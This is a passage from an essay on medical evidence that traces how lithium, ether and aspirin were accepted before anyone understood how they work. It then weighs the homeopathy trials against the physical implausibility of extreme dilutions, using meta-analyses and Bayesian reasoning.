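Howick lists theories that harmed patients, but some treatments helped patients before anyone could explain them. The usual examples are lithium for bipolar disorder and general anesthetics, which some defenders of opaque AI models cite as precedents. These examples are as selective as Howick's, since people forget most of the unexplained remedies that turned out to be useless. Lithium once looked like one of those useless remedies. Nineteenth-century doctors gave it for gout, asthma, diabetes and headaches, and 7Up originally contained it.

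### How a mistaken theory led to lithium

Bipolar disorder, formerly called manic-depressive illness, causes episodes of mania, in which people may be elated, restless and reckless, and usually episodes of depression as well. Psychiatrists began using lithium because of a mistaken theory about uric acid. Many Victorian doctors blamed the acid for illnesses of every kind, and lithium forms an unusually soluble salt with it. In *The Rise of a Legend*, Fountoulakis (2025) describes how the Danish psychiatrist Carl Lange mistook a sediment in his depressed patients' urine for uric acid and in 1886 suggested treating them with lithium. Lange used doses close to today's and reported good results. Around 1900, psychiatrists rejected the theory and stopped using lithium, which may have deprived their patients of a useful treatment for half a century.

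The Australian psychiatrist John Cade revived work on lithium after the Second World War, working alone in a disused hospital kitchen near Melbourne. He supposed that mania came from an excess of some normal substance in the body, much as an overactive thyroid produces too much hormone, and that the excess would pass into the urine. To test this, he injected patients' urine into the bellies of guinea pigs. By his measurements, the most toxic urine from manic patients killed at a dose of 0.25 ml per 30 grams of body weight, while urine from anyone else took at least 0.75 ml. Fountoulakis calls this observation mistaken. Urea, a waste product in urine, killed the animals in the same way, but manic patients had no more of it than other people. Cade wondered whether uric acid made urea more poisonous. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he injected lithium urate instead.

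Schioldann's *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry* quotes Cade's account of the next step. A urea solution killed five of ten guinea pigs, but all ten that received the same solution with lithium carbonate added survived, a better result than he had expected. He then gave other animals large doses of lithium carbonate without urea. After about two hours they became lethargic and hardly responded to anything, though they were fully conscious. Cade thought lithium had calmed them, but it had more likely begun to poison them, since later researchers could reproduce the lethargy only with toxic doses.

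Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten people with mania. In 1949 he reported that all ten had improved and five of them had gone home. His first patient, W.B., had spent five years in the hospital with unrelenting mania. W.B. recovered on lithium, relapsed after he stopped taking it, and recovered again within two weeks of restarting. This pattern is much better evidence than anything Cade got from the guinea pigs. A man might recover from a long mania by chance when he starts a new drug, but he is unlikely to also relapse by chance after he stops it and recover again after he restarts it. Still, Cade had only ten patients, whom he chose and assessed himself while hoping the drug would work, so his results couldn't show how often it does.

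In May 1950 W.B. died of lithium poisoning. Cade stopped using the drug and tried salts of rubidium, cerium and strontium in search of a safer alternative, but none of them worked.

### Schou's dice

Two other researchers in Melbourne, Charles Noack and Edward Trautner, made lithium treatment safer by measuring how much of it was in patients' blood. They used a flame photometer, which identifies metals by the light they give off when heated. They treated 100 patients, and none died. More than thirty of the patients had acute mania, and all but one of them improved.

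The Danish doctor Mogens Schou thought the Australian studies weren't rigorous enough. In *My journey with lithium*, he recalls that he never saw the patients in his own trial, which he published with three colleagues in 1954. He threw dice to decide which patients got lithium and which got a placebo, measured the blood levels and analyzed the data, while his colleagues treated and observed the patients. According to Lees's *Lithium*, some patients took lithium openly, and others switched between lithium and placebo every 14 days under double-blind conditions. Of 38 patients with mania, 14 clearly improved, 18 possibly improved and 6 did not.

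Because mania often ends by itself, Schou's team counted many patients as only possible successes and had good reason to compare lithium with a placebo. But their trial was small and mixed blinded with unblinded patients. Its best evidence is that mania promptly returned in every responder who stopped taking lithium. By early 1959, Schou could find published reports on only 370 patients worldwide who had been treated with lithium for mania. Their doctors said that 82% had improved, but only Schou's trial had a comparison group.

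### A "therapeutic myth"

Showing that a drug prevents episodes is harder than showing that it ends one, because the evidence is an absence of episodes. Schou and the psychiatrist Poul Christian Baastrup spent six and a half years following 88 patients with bipolar disorder or recurrent depression. To be included, a patient needed at least two episodes in the past year, or at least one a year for the past two years. In 1967 Baastrup and Schou reported that episodes became 87% less frequent after patients started lithium. The study had no comparison group, and everyone knew who was taking the drug.

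The next year Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd, of the Maudsley Hospital in London, published a critique, "Prophylactic Lithium; Another Therapeutic Myth?" Ban's *Neuropsychopharmacology in Historical Perspective* includes Blackwell's later account of the dispute. The critics objected to the lack of a control group and blinding, but their main worry was regression to the mean. People who enter a study because they have recently been very ill will usually be less ill afterward, regardless of treatment.

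This effect can be large. Suppose every patient has an average of one episode a year, at random times. In any year, about a quarter of them will have two or more. Researchers who recruit only those patients will find an average of 2.4 episodes in the year before treatment and one in the year after, a drop of 58% even if the drug does nothing.

A drop of 87% is much harder to explain by regression to the mean. In the same simple model, patients would have to average only about one episode every four years, and just 3% of them would qualify for the study in any given year. But Baastrup and Schou's patients had already had a median of nine episodes. The critics were right that the design couldn't rule out regression to the mean, but that effect probably didn't account for most of the improvement.

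Blackwell and Shepherd also applied Schou's method to 13 Maudsley patients who had taken imipramine, an antidepressant, and got similar results. They took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. But in a large 1984 American trial, imipramine was better than lithium at preventing further depression in people who had never had mania. So the method may have given similar results for the two drugs because both worked.

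The quarrel became personal. Schou had mentioned in a lecture that lithium had ended his brother's yearly depressions, and Shepherd decided that Schou was a believer rather than an investigator. According to Lees, many leading psychiatrists found it outlandish that a trace element could steady people's moods. But the published criticisms were about control groups, bias and statistics, not the lack of a known mechanism, so Schou could answer them with a better trial.

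### The 1970 trial

He hesitated to run one because half the patients would go without a drug that he believed prevented suffering and perhaps suicide. He chose a design that limited this risk. He and his colleagues took patients who had already been on lithium for at least a year and randomly assigned them to stay on it or switch to an identical-looking placebo. Anyone who relapsed left the trial and went back to lithium. The researchers analyzed the results as they came in so that they could stop as soon as the difference was statistically clear. The patients did not give informed consent, which fell well short of present standards.

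It lasted less than six months.

| Patients | Relapsed on placebo | Relapsed on lithium |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depression only | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Bipolar disorder | 12 of 22 | 0 of 28 |

Random assignment dealt with the charge of regression to the mean by making the two groups alike in how ill they had been. But the placebo group had stopped taking lithium, and if stopping brings on an episode, that group would relapse more often even if lithium had never prevented anything. Blackwell had seen the same difficulty in patients who stayed on antidepressants for years and relapsed when they stopped, since a doctor could conclude either that the drug had been preventing illness or that the patients had become dependent on it.

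Schou's group had some evidence against a withdrawal effect, which should have produced a burst of early relapses and a higher relapse rate than before treatment. Relapses were no more common in the first month after the switch to placebo than in the following four. Patients had first relapses at a rate of about 14% a month before they ever took lithium, less than 2% on it and 16% after they stopped. But these figures come from a small group of patients, and psychiatrists now know that abruptly stopping lithium can bring on episodes.

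The trial also couldn't show how well lithium works in people who start taking it. Its patients had all been on the drug for at least a year, so people who did badly or couldn't tolerate the side effects would mostly have stopped taking it before the trial began.

### What trials of lithium show now

*Challenging the Negative Perception of Lithium and Optimizing Its Long-Term Administration* reports that, on average across eight placebo-controlled trials published between 1970 and 1973, about 30% of patients relapsed on lithium and 70% on placebo. Most of these trials used the same kind of design. In *Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders*, Severus, Taylor and colleagues (2014) left out trials that took patients who were doing well on lithium and switched some of them to something else. In the other seven placebo-controlled trials, with 1,580 participants, people on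 lithium were 34% less likely to have a new episode (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). The reduction was 48% for mania and 22% for depression, though by the more cautious of two analyses the result for depression could have been due to chance. People on lithium were a third more likely to leave the trials for reasons other than an episode, such as side effects.

So lithium does prevent relapses, but far fewer than the 1970 table suggests. Even the newer estimate may be a little high, because in one of the older trials that Severus and colleagues kept, researchers had stabilized patients on lithium before randomizing them, so some in the placebo group had recently stopped taking it. Still, the evidence for lithium is better than for the alternatives. *Why is lithium [not] the drug of choice for bipolar disorder?* counts 21 randomized trials of lithium as a maintenance treatment, compared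 with four for valproate, the next most studied drug.

Lithium's effect on suicide is much less certain. Schou wrote that suicides and attempts were 10 to 15 times less frequent in patients on lithium, but that figure came from observational studies, and people who reliably take a drug for years may differ from those who don't. *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour* (Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues, 2022) combined twelve randomized trials with 2,578 participants. Two people on lithium killed themselves, compared with five in the other groups. The odds ratio was 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 2.49, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or substantial harm.

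Bschor, Adli and colleagues (2022), in *Letter of response to Nabi*, objected that Nabi and colleagues had left out 15 trials from before 2000. Nabi and colleagues had excluded them because older trials might not have reported every suicide, but they had also tried including them. The totals were then two suicides against seven, a difference that could still be due to chance. In their reply, Moncrieff, Plöderl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence does not confirm that lithium prevents suicide*, criticized earlier analyses for dropping every trial in which nobody died. *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* also leaves out trials with no events, but it gets larger numbers by counting attempts along with suicides and by including comparisons with other drugs. It finds that the odds of a suicidal act were about half as high on lithium, with an interval for the odds ratio from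 0.28 to 0.86.

Lithium may well prevent suicides, but the randomized trials have been too small to establish it. If 0.4% of patients on placebo kill themselves during a trial, researchers would need almost 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halves the rate. A Chinese study from August 2026 also linked lithium to less suicidal behavior, but it was observational, according to Psychiatric News' *Lithium reduces suicidal ideation behaviors in patients with bipolar disorder*.

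### Why ether needed no randomized trial

On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether vapor to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and the surgeon John Collins Warren cut a growth from the man's neck. The patient lay still and said afterward that he had felt little more than scraping. By the end of the year, surgeons in London were amputating legs under ether. Nobody had compared ether with a placebo, but its effect was obvious enough that a comparison was unnecessary.

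The size of the effect is part of the reason. Suppose that 2 in 100 patients lie still through an operation without ether and 90 in 100 do with it, a rate 45 times as high. In the 1950s, while defending the link between smoking and lung cancer, the statistician Jerome Cornfield showed that a hidden factor can account for the whole of such a ratio only if it is at least that many times as common in one group as in the other. So the patients who got ether would have to be at least 45 times as likely to have some unknown trait that lets people sleep through surgery. For the imaginary heart drug, with 500 deaths on placebo and 400 on the drug, a factor only 1.25 times as common in the placebo group might be enough to explain the difference.

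Timing also makes the effect of ether easier to judge than that of lithium. The pain of an amputation does not go away by itself within minutes, so a surgeon knows quite well what would have happened without ether. The patient loses consciousness soon after breathing it and wakes soon after it stops, and the surgeon can see the same sequence in the next patient. Holland's light switch works the same way. With mania, by contrast, doctors could not tell whether a patient who got better over three weeks would have recovered anyway, and with prevention they had to guess whether episodes would have occurred without lithium.

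A large effect can show that a treatment works without showing how safe it is. A few operations were enough to show that ether made people unconscious, but not how often it killed them. Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died under chloroform while a doctor removed her toenail in January 1848, about two months after the drug came into use as an alternative to ether. If an anesthetic kills one patient in 3,000, a surgeon can use it for years without seeing a death.

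Surgeons also couldn't directly observe what a patient experienced under anesthesia. They saw that patients lay still and later remembered nothing, but Kordas (2026) points out in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* that neither fact directly shows that a patient had no experience at the time. Stillness became weaker evidence in the 1940s, when anesthetists began adding muscle relaxants, because a patient given one may lie still only because he can't move.

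### From fats to proteins to circuits

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently discovered that the more readily an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. Anesthetists now measure potency by the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts them. The rule is that

MAC × solubility in oil ≈ constant.

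Typical textbook values show how well it works. Solubility here means the substance's concentration in the oil divided by its concentration in the gas above it.

| Anesthetic | MAC (% of an atmosphere) | Solubility in oil | Product (atmospheres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 104 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ether | 1.9 | 65 | 1.2 |
| Isoflurane | 1.2 | 91 | 1.1 |
| Halothane | 0.75 | 224 | 1.7 |
| Methoxyflurane | 0.16 | 970 | 1.6 |

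The potencies differ by a factor of 650, while the products differ by a factor of about 1.5. Because of this correlation, many scientists believed for much of the 20th century that anesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes around nerve cells and disturbing them. That was a reasonable guess, but proteins could also explain the correlation, because a molecule that dissolves easily in oil also fits easily into the oily pockets inside many of them.

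Several findings suggested that anesthetics act on proteins rather than fats. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anesthetics inhibit a firefly enzyme in a fat-free preparation, at concentrations matching those that anesthetize animals. Isoflurane comes in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat, yet one has a stronger effect on nerve cells. Alcohols with longer carbon chains dissolve better in oil, but beyond a certain length they stop working as anesthetics.

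Researchers then looked for the particular proteins. Propofol, the drug anesthetists most often inject at the start of an operation, acts on a receptor called GABA-A. There it strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits nerve cells. Propofol might bind in many places where it does nothing important, so binding alone doesn't show that this receptor matters. In 2003 researchers altered a single amino acid in one part of the receptor in mice. Propofol no longer stopped these mice from pulling away from a painful pinch, and they recovered from the drug sooner than normal mice. So the receptor makes a difference to what the drug does, at least in mice.

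Other anesthetics work differently. Ketamine mainly blocks a receptor for glutamate, a chemical that excites nerve cells. According to Kordas, propofol and the inhaled anesthetics mostly restrict communication between distant parts of the brain, while cells within each part may still fire and respond to sounds or touch. Ketamine reorganizes brain activity and may leave people with vivid inner experiences. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* reports that communication between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, weakens under anesthesia, but that not all anesthetics affect these pathways consistently.

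*Windows to Consciousness* traces the history from a lipid theory to a protein theory and now to a theory of neural circuits. Researchers still don't know how such different chemicals produce similar states of unconsciousness. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* adds that they don't know which of the many molecular targets matter most for clinical anesthesia, and *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* says that going under and waking up are separate processes and that going under needs much more study. Researchers have therefore understood part of how anesthetics work for about forty years, but nobody can yet trace the whole route from a receptor to the loss of consciousness.

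### Aspirin before 1971

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it for seventy years without knowing how it worked. This hardly mattered for pain and fever, because a thermometer shows within hours whether a fever has come down, and a patient can say whether her headache has gone.

Aspirin's benefit against heart attacks was harder to establish. In the 1940s Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed a lot of aspirin gum after having their tonsils out sometimes bled badly. He reasoned that aspirin might prevent the clots that cause heart attacks and gave it to thousands of men. In 1956 he reported that none of about 8,000 had suffered one. That result is implausibly good, and with no comparison group, few doctors took notice. He was right about the benefit, but showing it took randomized trials, which began in the 1970s. Doctors understood aspirin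 equally poorly in both uses. They needed a trial for heart attacks because the benefit is small and delayed, and most people who take the drug would not have had a heart attack that year anyway.

In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Later work found that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. Most cells can make more of the enzyme, but platelets can't, so an affected platelet stays less sticky for the rest of its lifespan of about ten days. That is why a low daily dose is enough for Mr Jones, the heart attack patient whose treatment rested on trials alone.

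### Degrees of ignorance

"We don't know how it works" can mean very different things.

| What people know | Example | What they can't yet say |
|---|---|---|
| It works, but nobody has a tested explanation | Ether in October 1846 | Where in the body it acts |
| There are rival explanations | Anesthetics around 1980 | Whether they act on fats or proteins |
| It has several known targets | Lithium today | Which targets matter, and how they affect mood |
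| It has a known main target | Propofol today | How its effect on the receptor leads to unconsciousness |
| The target and most of the route are known | Low-dose aspirin against clots today | Which patients it will save |

Lithium's mechanism is partly understood. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* describes how it inhibits GSK-3β, an enzyme that helps regulate how excitable nerve cells are and how they change their connections. Lithium can occupy a site on the enzyme that normally holds magnesium, and it may also promote a chemical change that switches the enzyme off. *Lithium-induced neuroprotection in bipolar disorder* describes a second target, the enzymes that recycle inositol, which cells use to relay signals. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* concludes that the benefits are best explained by several such actions together.

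But no one has shown that lithium must act on a particular enzyme to stabilize a patient's mood, which is the kind of evidence the altered mice provided for propofol. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* lists effects on neurotransmitters, inflammation, hormones, mitochondria and much else, but says that the mechanisms behind lithium's effect on mood still need to be worked out. A long list like this can give a false impression of understanding. Lithium is a small ion that gets into cells throughout the body, so it probably changes many things that have nothing to do with bipolar disorder. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (2025) treats uric acid, which Victorian doctors targeted with lithium, as the earliest proposed mechanism. Some current proposals may turn out to be wrong, as that one did.

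### What doctors knew, and what the missing mechanism cost

Doctors who used these drugs without knowing how they worked still knew a good deal about their effects. An anesthetist in 1900 could tell how deeply a patient was anesthetized from his breathing, pupils and muscle tone, and could lighten the anesthesia by giving less. Anesthetists can also use MAC, which relates dose to movement, without a theory of consciousness. Psychiatrists know that lithium takes a week or more to calm mania, and that too much of it causes vomiting, tremor and eventually coma. They also know roughly how much should be in the blood. *Lithium first choice* (Bauer, 2026) gives the ideal range for long-term treatment as 0.6 to 0.8 millimoles per liter.

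Lithium's safe range is narrow, and early users did not know it. Around the time of Cade's report, several American heart patients died after using a lithium salt in place of table salt, which gave the drug what *Lithium in mania and depression* calls a "sinister reputation". The kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of sodium, so people on a low-salt diet were at especially high risk of poisoning. Protecting them required knowing how the kidneys handle lithium and measuring its level in their blood; knowing how it acts on mood would not have saved them. Researchers learned to do both while the effect on mood was still unexplained.

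Not knowing how lithium works has been a bigger problem in the search for better drugs. When Cade wanted something as effective as lithium but less toxic, he could only test other metals by trial and error. More than 75 years later, Bauer still regards lithium as the gold standard for long-term treatment. If researchers knew which of its actions steadies mood, they could look for a drug that does only that, without harming the kidneys and thyroid. Several researchers have proposed starting with GSK-3, but so far no drug designed that way has replaced lithium. Psychiatrists also can't test in advance who will benefit. They rely on rules of thumb, such as Schou's observation that lithium works best in people who are completely well between episodes and have relatives with the same illness.

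But knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee a better drug. Once scientists understood how aspirin works, they found that cyclooxygenase comes in two main forms and designed painkillers that block only one, to spare the stomach. One of these, rofecoxib, caused fewer serious stomach problems, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial in which people taking it had more heart attacks and strokes.

Doctors accepted lithium, ether and aspirin without knowing how they worked, but they had no strong reason to think these drugs couldn't work. A dose of lithium or ether contains enough of the substance to clearly affect the body, even if the effect is only toxic. Good trial results are harder to accept when a remedy contains nothing that could have an effect.

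## Rejecting positive trials because no mechanism seems possible: homeopathy

Homeopathy is the best-known remedy of this kind. The German doctor Samuel Hahnemann introduced it in 1796, after taking cinchona bark, a malaria treatment, and developing what he thought were malaria symptoms. He concluded that a substance that causes symptoms in a healthy person can cure a disease with similar symptoms. He also taught that diluting and shaking a remedy makes it stronger. Cukaci, Freissmuth and colleagues (2020), in *Against all odds*, point out that many people have swallowed quinine, the drug in the bark, without getting a fever. They suspect that Hahnemann had an immune reaction to it.

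Researchers have since run several hundred randomized trials of homeopathy, and many had positive results. Most scientists reject those results, largely because many of the remedies are too dilute to contain any of the substance on the label. Homeopaths complain that this breaks the rules of evidence-based medicine, since a trial is supposed to show whether a treatment works without anyone having to explain how.

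### Diluting past the last molecule

To make a 1C remedy, a pharmacist mixes one part of a substance with 99 parts of water or alcohol and shakes the mixture hard. Mixing one part of the result with another 99 parts of liquid gives 2C, and so on. Suppose the pharmacist starts with a mole of quinine, which is about 324 grams and contains 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. Each step carries forward a hundredth of them, so after twelve steps the expected number is

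6.02 × 10²³ / 100¹² ≈ 0.6.

A 12C preparation therefore has a slightly better than even chance of containing no quinine. Homeopaths often use 30C, a dilution by a factor of 10⁶⁰. A patient would have to take about 1.7 × 10³⁶ such preparations to expect a single molecule of quinine.

Some homeopaths reply that water retains a memory of substances once dissolved in it. Cukaci and colleagues cite measurements showing that the network of bonds between water molecules rearranges within about 50 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Ordinary water also contains traces of some substances that homeopaths use, such as arsenic, and it is hard to see why it would retain a memory of only the one the pharmacist intended. Cukaci and colleagues also argue that the second law of thermodynamics rules out any lasting order in the water, but crystals and hard disks store information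 without violating that law. The measured speed at which the bonds rearrange is much better evidence against water memory.

Some remedies are less dilute. In *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment*, Mathie, Ramparsad and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 trials, 39 of which used a remedy below 12C. Such a remedy may contain a real dose of something, so the argument from missing molecules doesn't apply to it.

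People were testing highly dilute remedies by the 1830s, when a homeopath in Nuremberg challenged a critic to try 30C salt and feel the effects for himself. A group of citizens filled 50 vials with the remedy and 50 with melted snow, shuffled them, sealed the list of which was which, and handed vials out to 54 volunteers. Of the 50 volunteers who reported back three weeks later, five had noticed something unusual after taking the remedy and three after taking melted snow.

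### What reviewers of the trials found

The first large review, by Jos Kleijnen and two colleagues in 1991, covered 107 controlled trials. Ullman (2021), in *An Analysis of Four Government-Funded Reviews of Research on Homeopathic Medicine*, counts 81 as positive, 24 as negative and 2 as inconclusive. Ullman promotes homeopathy, but he quotes a remark that both sides cite. The reviewers wrote that they would have been ready to accept that homeopathy can work "if only the mechanism of action were more plausible". So they let mechanisms decide the matter, at a time when the founders of evidence-based medicine were warning doctors against relying on mechanisms.

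Later reviewers pooled the results, mostly as odds ratios for improvement, where a value above 1 favors homeopathy. The 2017 review used a standardized difference, the gap between the group averages divided by how widely patients' scores vary. In that review, values below 0.4 count as small. Most of the figures below come from *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023).

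| Review | All pooled trials | Better trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Linde and colleagues, 1997 | 89 trials: odds ratio 2.45 (2.05 to 2.93) | 26 trials: 1.66 (1.33 to 2.08) |
| Shang and colleagues, 2005 | 110 trials: no pooled figure published | 21 trials: 1.32 (1.01 to 1.69); the 8 largest: 1.14 (0.84 to 1.54) |
| Mathie and colleagues, 2014, remedies chosen for each patient | 22 trials: 1.53 (1.22 to 1.91) | 3 trials: 1.98 (1.16 to 3.38) |
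| Mathie and colleagues, 2017, same remedy for everyone | 54 trials: standardized difference 0.33 (0.21 to 0.44) | 3 trials: 0.18 (−0.09 to 0.46) |

Klaus Linde's team concluded in 1997 that placebo effects could not completely explain the results of homeopathy trials. According to Mathie and colleagues, the team later published an analysis that weakened this conclusion.

Aijing Shang and colleagues matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional drugs for the same conditions. They expected small trials to exaggerate benefits, because small trials with unimpressive results often go unpublished, and they found this pattern in both groups. They then looked only at the large, higher-quality trials, eight of homeopathy and six of conventional drugs. In these trials, conventional drugs still clearly beat placebo but homeopathy did not, so Shang's team judged that the effects of homeopathy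 were probably placebo effects.

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a large trial. Rainer Lüdtke and a colleague ranked Shang's 21 higher-quality homeopathy trials by size and repeated the analysis with different cut-offs. Hamre and colleagues report that homeopathy was significantly better than placebo when the analysis included the 14, 15, 16, 18, 19 or 20 largest trials, but not when it included 17, or 13 or fewer. A result that changes like this with the cut-off is too close to the threshold for statistical significance to support a firm claim either way. Ullman adds that six of the eight large trials gave every patient the same remedy, although traditional homeopaths choose one for each person.

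*Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014), the most favorable recent review, covers trials of remedies chosen for each patient. Mathie worked for the British Homeopathic Association, but his team was careful. Of 32 trials, they rated 20 at high risk of bias and 12 at uncertain risk, and treated only three of those 12 as reliable evidence. Half of the trials had fewer than 44 patients. The team concluded that the remedies may have small specific effects, but urged caution because of the quality of the evidence.

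Hamre and colleagues made a much bolder claim. They reviewed six earlier meta-analyses and rated the evidence for individually chosen remedies as "high" on the GRADE scale, a rating that only 13% of one large set of mainstream reviews had reached. This rating is hard to defend because it rests mainly on the trials that Mathie's team had found to be of low or unclear quality, and assessors using GRADE are supposed to mark evidence down for risk of bias. The six meta-analyses also overlap, with only 182 different trials among the 310 they include, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

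Failure to publish some trials probably inflates the estimates. When Mathie and colleagues adjusted their 2017 result for publication bias, the standardized difference fell from 0.33 to 0.16. In 2022 Gerald Gartlehner and other researchers in Austria compared homeopathy trials with the public registries where researchers are supposed to record their plans in advance. They found that nearly 38% of the registered trials had never been published, that about half of the published trials had never been registered, and that a quarter of the primary outcomes differed from those in the registry. They concluded that the effects of the remedies may be significantly overestimated (University for Continuing Education Krems, *Poor research practices in homeopathy*). They also found a difference between registered and unregistered trials, but with only 19 trials it could easily have been due to chance.

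If homeopathy were an ordinary drug, a cautious reader of these reviews might say that it probably has a small effect and needs better trials. Concluding that it almost certainly does nothing requires evidence from outside the trials.

### The implausibility argument

The philosopher Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, found that critics of homeopathy often move from physics to medicine without spelling out how. He reconstructs their argument in three lines:

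1. It is very implausible that there could be a mechanism by which the supposed active component of a homeopathic remedy works.
2. If it is very implausible that there could be a mechanism for how a component works, then it is very unlikely that the component works.
3. So it is very unlikely that the supposed active component works.

The argument concerns only what dilution and shaking are supposed to add to the pill. A patient may still feel better after a long talk with a sympathetic homeopath, or because she expects to. Turner also notes that many critics say homeopathy "cannot" work, which requires much more evidence than the claim that it is very unlikely to work.

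The second premise is safe, because a remedy can't be more likely to work than to have some way of working. So the argument depends on the first premise. That premise is well supported for a 30C pill, because no molecule of the original substance remains to bind to anything in the body, and no known property of water could produce an effect in its place. The premise is much weaker for a remedy at 2C or 3C, where a critic has to rely instead on the lack of any good reason to think that like cures like.

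In 2010 the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on whether the evidence justified government policy on homeopathy. The committee called the idea that extreme dilutions keep an imprint of dissolved substances scientifically implausible, and added that even if water had a memory, nobody could explain why a sugar pill would share it. But it refused to count this against the remedies. It said that whether a treatment works matters more than how, that doctors had used some effective treatments before they understood them, and that conclusions should come from rigorous randomized trials.

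Turner replies that the committee confused lacking a known mechanism with having positive reasons to think none exists. In 1949 John Cade could not say how lithium calmed mania, but nothing known at the time implied that it couldn't. For 30C remedies, scientists do have such reasons. One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask what else would have to be wrong if the treatment worked. Lithium can work without any established chemistry being wrong. But if a 30C pill works, then either a substance can act on the body when none of it is there, or water and sugar have properties that physicists and chemists have missed, even though these are among the most closely studied materials.

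Turner adopts Howick's strict conditions for good mechanistic reasoning and argues that the committee's own statements about dilution meet them. He concludes that anyone who believes these statements, as the committee did, should treat them as strong evidence that the remedies don't work, but he doesn't claim that the statements are true.

The committee's rule has the practical advantage that a report based on trials can persuade people who distrust arguments from physics, and the committee reached its negative verdict without such arguments. But the rule makes that verdict depend on whichever review of the trials looks best at the time. Four years later, Mathie's three reliable trials gave an odds ratio of 1.98, and a committee that refused to consider plausibility would have had trouble explaining why this result didn't convince it.

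### Prayers for patients who had already recovered

Leibovici's prayer trial, which Williamson used to defend the Russo-Williamson thesis, is an extreme case of a positive trial for which no mechanism seems possible. Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients into two groups. The prayer group had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, but not significantly fewer deaths.

This trial is unusually easy to interpret because the prayer couldn't have changed how nurses treated the patients or how doctors measured their fevers. All of that was over before anyone drew lots. If Leibovici reported the trial honestly, only chance can explain its positive results. He also looked at three outcomes, and with a 5% false-positive rate, three independent outcomes have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. The two positive results weren't independent of each other,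 since patients who are feverish for longer also tend to stay in the hospital longer.

Turner argues that homeopathy resembles the prayer case because in both we reject a result based on very general knowledge about the world. The resemblance is only partial. For the prayer to work, a cause would have to come after its effect. For a 30C pill to work, water and sugar would need an unknown property, which is far-fetched but doesn't contradict anything as basic as the order of cause and effect. Defenders of prayer can reply that it is supernatural and exempt from ordinary causation, and defenders of homeopathy can appeal to quantum effects in water. Neither reply helps much unless someone can say what we would observe if it were true, and then observe it.

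### How far a positive trial should change anyone's mind

The Bayesian reasoning applied earlier to the prayer trial also applies to homeopathy. With the same figures, an 80% chance of a positive result if the remedy works and 5% if it doesn't, one positive trial multiplies the odds that it works by 16. That raised a drug's chance of working from 50% to 94%, but it raises a remedy's chance from one in a million to only about 16 in a million. It can therefore be reasonable to accept the drug and dismiss the remedy even if their trials are equally good and both positive.

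Enough positive trials could still prove that a homeopathic remedy works. Five independent positive trials would multiply the odds by 16⁵, or a little over a million, which would raise the remedy's probability of working from one in a million to about an even chance. Only someone who starts from a probability of exactly zero can never change their mind. Starting from zero is too dogmatic for a claim about the properties of water, though it may be right for the claim that a prayer works backward in time.

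The difficulty is the word "independent". Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five trials share a flaw that makes them come out positive whether or not the remedy works. The flaw might be a supplier whose placebos taste different, or a habit of leaving out patients who did badly. The probability of five positive results is then

- 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 if the remedy works, and
- 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.01 if it doesn't.

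Together the five trials now multiply the odds by only 33.

| Probability before any trial | After one positive trial | After five independent ones | After five, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | over 99.99% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 in a million | 16 in a million | 51% | 33 in a million |

A small risk of a shared flaw hardly changes the result for the ordinary drug in the first row, but it greatly changes the results for the other two. More trials of the same kind don't help, because together they can never multiply the odds by more than 100 while the 1% risk remains. Two positive trials would multiply the odds by 52, which is more than five would. A treatment that works should still fail one trial in five at this power, so a long unbroken run of successes begins to look like a sign of the flaw.

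The real trials had mixed results. In Hamre and colleagues' count, 15 of the 54 trials pooled in 2017 significantly favored homeopathy. If the remedies did nothing and only chance were at work, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about three such trials. If the remedies instead had a weak effect that gave each trial a 28% chance of success, the observed count would be about three million times as likely as by chance alone. Taken at face value, that would be enough to overcome odds of a million to one against the remedies working.

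But suppose the remedies are useless, and sloppy blinding and selective publication give each trial the same 28% chance of a positive result. We would then expect the same tally. Repeating trials helps researchers rule out chance, but it doesn't help them distinguish a weak effect from a bias of the same size. Such a bias is plausible here, because Mathie and colleagues rated 49 of their 75 trials at high risk of bias and could confirm for only 17 that the companies supplying the remedies had given no support.

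No one can measure a starting probability of one in a million for homeopathy, and Williamson's complaint that such figures are subjective applies here too. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. Someone who starts at a more generous one in a thousand, and allows for a flaw shared by the trials, still ends up at only 3% after five positive trials.

### Circular reasoning, past mistakes and double standards

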